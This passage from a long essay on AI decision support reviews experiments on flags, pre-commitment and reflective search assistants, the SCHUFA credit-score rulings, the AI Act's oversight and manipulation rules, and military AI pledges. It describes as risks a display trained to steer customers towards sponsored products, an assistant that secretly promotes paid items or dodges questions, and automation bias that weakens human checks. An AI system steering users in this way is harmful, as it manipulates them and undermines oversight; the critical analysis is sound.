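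Comparing how strongly people followed each kind of advice shows a drawback of flags. The table gives the factor by which a recommendation or flag multiplied the odds of calling the police, so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Clinicians, instruction | Clinicians, flag | Non-experts, instruction | Non-experts, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

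Flags weakened the fair model's influence too. Non-experts barely responded to flags from either model, so flags protected them from bad advice mainly because they ignored good advice as well. Clinicians still gave some weight to the fair model's flags and none to the biased model's, as a designer would hope. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians stopped finding the biased model reasonable because it called for the police so often. But each of these groups had only about 80 clinicians, and the margin of error for those who saw biased flags still includes a racial disparity as large as the one that instructions produced. The experiment also measured whom people sent but not whether that was the right choice, so we don't know whether ignoring the fair model made decisions worse.

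A flag isn't neutral either. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that a descriptive system leaves a person to judge what to do with the information, but can still be biased towards particular goals and values. In the hotline example, someone must decide how likely violence has to be before the flag appears. Whether they choose 5% or 50% depends on whether they think it is worse to endanger a paramedic or to send armed police to a frightened man.

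### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also delay the advice without changing it. If a judge has to record her own estimate of a defendant's risk before she sees the score, the score can't anchor that estimate, and she can compare the two. In Green and Chen's experiment, the racial disparity in how people used a risk score nearly vanished when they recorded their own estimates first. Shoppers were also less influenced by a negative AI summary when they had read the reviews first.

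*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs that force people to think, with 199 participants. One required a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, one made people wait for the suggestion, and one showed it only on request. As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than simply showing a suggestion and an explanation did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

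Deciding first is also weak protection for people who have little basis for their own judgment. In the face-matching study, people answered before they saw the machine's suggestion, yet a bad machine still made them much less accurate on hard pairs. A patient who knows nothing about knee surgery can write down a first impression, but it gives her little reason to doubt what she reads next.

This arrangement also gives institutions a useful record of what people thought before the machine influenced them. If the prison officials in Catalonia entered their own assessments first, for example, the prison system could compare their first and final answers to see how often they changed their minds after seeing the score.

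### An assistant that asks questions

Search companies could add an assistant that helps people judge sources instead of giving them an answer. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built one and tested it with 261 people. Each person answered one medical question, such as whether traction helps with low back pain, and could search however they liked. One group saw ordinary links. The second also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The third saw the same summary beside a chat assistant. The assistant encouraged people to check who had published a claim and what other sources said about it, and avoided answering the medical question.

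| What people saw | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and wrong summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, wrong summary and assistant | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary clearly reduced accuracy. The assistant may have recovered some of the loss, but a 9-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. People with the assistant still scored almost 14 points below those who saw only links. Bink and colleagues say the two groups did equally well because this gap was not statistically significant by their strict standard, but it is too large to treat as no difference.

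The assistant's main drawback was the time it took. People talked to it for about three minutes on average, nearly always before they searched, and then fewer than half opened a result. Across all groups, those who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely both to open a result and to be right, but the assistant does seem to have used up effort that people might have spent reading. Several participants found it tedious, and one complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Another said it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking".

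Some of these problems come from this particular design. The assistant couldn't see people's queries or results, so it couldn't point out that the summary contradicted the pages below it. It also appeared at the start, before people had anything to evaluate. An assistant that stepped in after people had read the summary might take less of their time and be more useful, but Bink and colleagues have not tested that version.

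Reflection also can't supply evidence missing from the page. In the search results, extracts that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", although the right answer was "no" for two of the three treatments. Someone who followed the assistant's advice to compare several sources could still have found that most agreed on the wrong answer.

### Training the display on the decision

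Engineers usually train a model to predict accurately and then show the prediction to a person. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, instead train the display so that the person decides well. Take a lender who must approve or refuse loans. Let x be an application, y what later happened to the loan, and ℓ the cost of a wrong decision. Ordinary training chooses a model f to minimise

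Σ ℓ(y, f(x))

over past loans. Hilgard and colleagues choose a display φ to minimise

Σ ℓ(y, h(φ(x)))

where h is the decision that a person makes after seeing the display. The system gets no credit for a correct prediction that the lender misreads or ignores.

Training usually works by calculating how a small change to the model would affect the cost, but nobody has a formula for h. The algorithm therefore builds a stand-in for the person, written ĥ ("h-hat"), and repeats four steps:

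1. Turn a sample of cases into displays, using the current version of φ.
2. Show the displays to people and record what they decide.
3. Train ĥ to predict those decisions from the displays.
4. Hold ĥ fixed and adjust φ so that the decisions ĥ predicts have the lowest cost, given the known outcomes.

The stand-in needs to be accurate only for displays like the ones people have just seen. Each round changes the displays, so the engineers then have to ask people again.

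In the first experiment, twelve computer science students looked at flat pictures of three-dimensional clouds of dots and said whether each cloud formed an X or an O. The algorithm learned the angle from which to draw the clouds. Accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, although nobody told the students the right answers. Some angles that let a computer classify every cloud correctly produced pictures that people couldn't read, so accuracy for a machine and usefulness to a person are separate goals.

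The second experiment used real loans and about 6,000 decisions by online workers. The display was a computer-generated face, presented as an algorithmic assistant, whose expression changed with the application. Workers judged 57.5% of loans correctly without advice and 69% with the trained face. That was no better than showing them the predicted probability of default, and the model alone scored 73%. People who saw the face reported relying more on the loan data, but they may have misjudged what influenced them. A face also makes it hard to explain to a borrower why the lender refused the loan.

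The best evidence for the method comes from a simulated emergency department, where a patient's risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient had waited before coming in. The software had no data on the delay, but race and income were correlated with it, so a model trained for accuracy used them as substitutes. A simulated doctor who knew the delay and always added it to the score therefore counted it twice, and accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 89% for the software alone. When Hilgard and colleagues trained the model to suit such a doctor, accuracy reached 100%. For another simulated doctor, the trained model stopped using race and income. Gillis's recruiter, by contrast, needed to see group averages because she had a false belief about them. So the information a system should leave out depends on what the person already knows. Real doctors, however, would be much less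 consistent than the simulated ones.

Hilgard and colleagues warn that optimising for human decisions "should not be considered lightly". A system has to learn people's biases before it can correct them. Those biases are sensitive information, and the system may serve goals that differ from its users' goals. The algorithm works the same way whatever the goal. If a shop replaced the known outcome in step 4 with a sale of the sponsored product, the four steps would train a display to steer customers towards that product, and the shop would also have a model of their biases.

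### When equal time misleads

Epstein and colleagues suggest that search results about elections may need an equal-time rule. Applying such a rule to every subject would create false balance, presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

Suppose that nine of ten equally good trials favour exercises for a knee injury and one favours surgery. As in the earlier example, each trial has a 70% chance of favouring the better treatment, and the patient starts with even odds. If she reads all ten, she should put the probability that surgery is better at about 0.1%. On an alternating page, she reads one trial for each side, and if she takes them as a fair sample, she stays at 50%. Alternating removes the ranking's slant when the standard is equal time for each side, but it leaves her badly misinformed about what the ten trials show.

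In Pogacar's experiment on health searches, people did best when eight in ten results were right. Replacing three of those eight with wrong ones to reach an even split would probably have made people less accurate.

For questions like these, a page could give each side space in proportion to the evidence, or open with a sentence such as "nine of ten trials favoured exercises". Either way, someone has to assess the evidence and will sometimes get it wrong, particularly when a minority view later turns out to be right. That risk is a reason to show the dissenting trial and describe it accurately, but not to give it half the page.

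The objection is much weaker for elections, where there is no expert answer to compare the page with. Even there, giving each side equal time shouldn't mean giving a false claim about a candidate the same standing as a true one.

### Correction as a form of steering

By the definition used here, all of these designs are themselves steering. A banner that stops a voter from switching to Cameron changes her decision through the way it presents information, and so does a label that sends a reader to the other side. Designers can't avoid influencing people by doing nothing, since every page has to put something first, but that doesn't mean all influence is equally acceptable.

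A useful test of a design is to misapply it and see whether it still works. If it doesn't, people are probably using their own judgement. When Rieger and colleagues hid results at random, people avoided them just as much, so hiding gives whoever controls it the same power whether the purpose is good or bad. The biased flags in the hotline experiment passed the test because they had no measurable influence on anyone, though this was partly because non-experts ignored the fair flags too. A banner might well fail, because a voter can't easily check a claim about 30 pages she hasn't read.

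Rieger and colleagues recommend hiding search results only for the user's benefit and with the user's consent, explaining why each result is hidden, and letting users correct the system or turn the feature off. Consent matters because a person who asks for help with her confirmation bias is in a different position from one who is given it without asking. However, the people most attached to their opinions may be the least likely to consent.

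### Matching the design to the decision

Alternating results suit choices, such as elections, that have a few options and depend on the person's own values. The search engine should choose at random which side comes first. For an outside group that can't change the ranking, a banner with labels is the next best remedy, provided the group publishes how it scores the pages.

A page about a medical or scientific question needs to reflect the strength of the evidence. Warnings can help there if they state what is wrong and supply the missing fact, but a general reminder to be careful probably won't do much.

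Professionals who have their own evidence are best suited to deciding before they see the system's output. A radiologist can read a scan before the software marks it, and a judge can estimate a risk before she sees the score. The extra time is justified when a mistake would be serious and the person knows enough to form a useful first opinion. If an emergency leaves no time for two decisions and the system is likely to be biased, a descriptive flag is a reasonable compromise. But if the system is accurate and fair, and people already tend to ignore it, replacing its instructions with flags could make their decisions worse.

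Forcing people to reflect during everyday searches, such as checking an opening time, would waste their time and teach them to click through the prompts. An assistant that asks questions makes more sense when someone wants to learn how to evaluate sources, or when they can choose to use it after finding two pages that disagree.

Training a display on decision quality requires many similar decisions and a reliable record of how each one turned out. Reading scans can meet both conditions when a biopsy later settles the diagnosis. Lending meets them only in part, because nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The choice between surgery and exercises is a poor fit because only the result of the chosen treatment is known for each patient. A system trained on patients' later satisfaction might also learn to reassure them about whichever treatment they had chosen.

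## What the law counts as a human decision

Some laws restrict decisions made by machines, so courts need a way to tell whether a person or a machine made a decision. They can ask who formally made it or what determined it. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan because the applicant has a low credit score. The employee formally made the decision, but the score may have determined it.

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. To try to prevent this, European data protection authorities say in their guidance on the GDPR that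 human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee could have both and still accept nearly everything the machine proposes.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In July 2018, a woman known in court papers as OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land, the credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a model made for TeamBank. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by OQ.

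OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret Article 22.

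The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected SCHUFA's defence. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. Producing a credit score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

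The judges also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because it would not have decided anything, and the bank could not have explained it, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA made a decision when it calculated the score, even if the bank later made its own. An employee's signature on the refusal letter does not change that.

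PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case in November 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one factor among many, but the court found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. The court required the Hesse commissioner to make SCHUFA explain which of OQ's data had affected the score, starting with the most influential.

### How much influence is enough

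The Court of Justice did not define "strongly", and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts soon disagreed about its meaning. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and companies pay for its scores. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof of this for each refusal, which applicants could rarely supply because they cannot see how a bank decides.

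Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that an applicant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. SCHUFA's side had pointed out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves, but the court answered that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. On this point, the test in German law is what determined the decision rather than who was supposed to make it.

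Even so, a score can be decisive in this sense without changing many of the lender's decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its employees would have refused 90 of them anyway, based on their incomes and debts, the score changed about five decisions. If they would have refused only 20, it changed about 75. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a court can tell them apart only if it knows what employees would have decided without the score. A presumption is a reasonable substitute for that knowledge, because the applicant has no way to get it.

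The court did not settle what evidence would be enough to rebut the presumption, and sent the case back to Dresden along with three similar ones. It is also unclear how far the SCHUFA reasoning extends to a score that one organisation both calculates and uses, as in the Catalan prison system. The Court of Justice was partly concerned about responsibility falling between two companies, and that problem does not arise when a single organisation does both.

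Under the October ruling, SCHUFA has to explain a score only after another company has relied on it to someone's disadvantage, so a person who suspects an error cannot use the right to an explanation before applying for a loan. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the rulings set a dangerous course. According to Pfitzer, the GDPR also does not entitle people to learn how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. An applicant can therefore find out that a recent change of address lowered her score, but not how well the model predicts who will repay.

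The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that an early compromise among member states dropped this change. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

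### Oversight under the AI Act

While Article 22 protects the person a decision affects, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the person who uses the machine's output. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness and some that help judges interpret facts and law. Companies must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

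Article 14 also names automation bias. Overseers must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions, as in machine-in-the-loop decision making. But awareness is a modest goal, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

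The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. This should catch some careless mistakes, but fewer if both people see the same misleading suggestion.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exemption can apply to software that only prepares for a human assessment, unless the software profiles people. The Act's introductory text gives indexing and searching files as examples. These examples are hard to reconcile with the evidence on search, because software that chooses which documents a judge reads first can change what she concludes. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice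 refused to treat a score as only a "preparatory act" because that would have left a gap in people's protection.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards they need before the duties begin.

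| Part of the AI Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

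### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies give a false sense of security, and a government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame that official.

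In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence partly because the judge had seen a risk score produced by commercial software whose workings were secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limitations and did not treat a score as decisive. The court thus justified the software's use partly by the judge's discretion. But a judge who sincerely believes that a score was only one consideration may be wrong, and nobody can check this from the sentence imposed.

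Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

There are still good reasons to keep oversight rules. People catch some errors when they have evidence that the machine lacks, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. Someone refused a loan may also need to explain that a debt in her file belongs to another person with the same name, and the GDPR's right to human intervention gives her somebody to tell. Abolishing the rules without replacing them with something like Green's review would leave the same bad algorithms running with fewer checks.

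The objection is therefore stronger against treating a human's presence as proof that a system is safe than against requiring a human. Much depends on whether anyone tests how well the overseers catch errors. A regulator could plant errors in a sample of cases, as researchers have done with doctors, and count how many the overseers corrected. If they caught few, the agency using the algorithm could no longer cite their presence to defend it.

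### Human control of military decisions

Governments have begun to make similar promises about war. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said: "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

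This agreement has no published text. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that it appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is broader than Bessent's version and arguably stronger, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. In Bessent's wording, the machine makes the decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

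Neither version addresses what information the humans receive. Suppose a system shows an officer a possible target with four sensor readings that suggest a weapons store, but leaves out a report of families sheltering next door. The officer approves the strike. A human took part and the machine did not act alone, so both governments could say they had kept their commitments. Article 14 of the AI Act would not apply, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A commitment that addressed steering would have to cover what the officer sees, how much time the officer has to check it, and whether any of it comes from outside the system.

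### Manipulation

The patient with the injured knee makes the decision herself, unlike someone whose case a bank or judge decides. She therefore needs a different kind of protection, and the rules that matter most to her are those on how companies may present information.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to a ban on steering. It applies only to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

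The ban compares what people decided with what they would otherwise have decided, as an influence audit does. Its other conditions make it much narrower than the definition of steering used here. An assistant that secretly promotes sponsored novels may well be deceptive and change what people choose, but a disappointing novel is not a significant harm. An assistant that used the same methods to sell unnecessary operations would be much more likely to fall under the ban. A ranking that places a good page low because earlier users rarely clicked it would probably fall outside the ban, since nobody used a manipulative technique. Under the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

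### Ranking and paid results

The Digital Markets Act turned the principle behind the Google Shopping case into a general rule. Article 6(5) forbids "gatekeepers", the large platforms the Commission designates, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The definition of ranking includes the prominence virtual assistants give to products, even when only one result appears, so a gatekeeper cannot avoid the rule merely by replacing its list with a single answer. But the test is whether the gatekeeper favours its own products and services over those of competitors, so a search engine that sells neither operations nor physiotherapy can slant a page heavily towards surgery without breaking this rule.

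Other laws require companies to disclose how they rank things. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and the reasons for each criterion's relative importance. The Act treats search engines as a separate category, but Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. An older law, Regulation 2019/1150, requires search engines to publish their main ranking criteria. A draft from the Council of the European Union would repeal that regulation as part of the same package that would reform the GDPR.

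This kind of disclosure helps auditors and competing businesses more than it helps the patient. If she read that an engine considers relevance, quality and location, she still would not know that this page omits six trials. Even complete disclosure has limits, since the prosecutor could steer a judge who knew exactly how the test worked.

EU consumer law always treats it as unfair for a company to show search results without clearly disclosing advertisements and any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. The law defines ranking regardless of the technology used, so the same rule should apply to a shopping assistant that searches a catalogue and puts a paid product first. Recommendations in a long conversation may not all count as search results, but a company that hides its commercial intent can also break the general ban on misleading omissions.

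Labels may satisfy the law without changing many decisions, as in the experiment with sponsored books. A label on a product also doesn't show how the conversation led to that product. In Li's headphone example, the shopper would not have learned from a "Sponsored" label which question the assistant had avoided.
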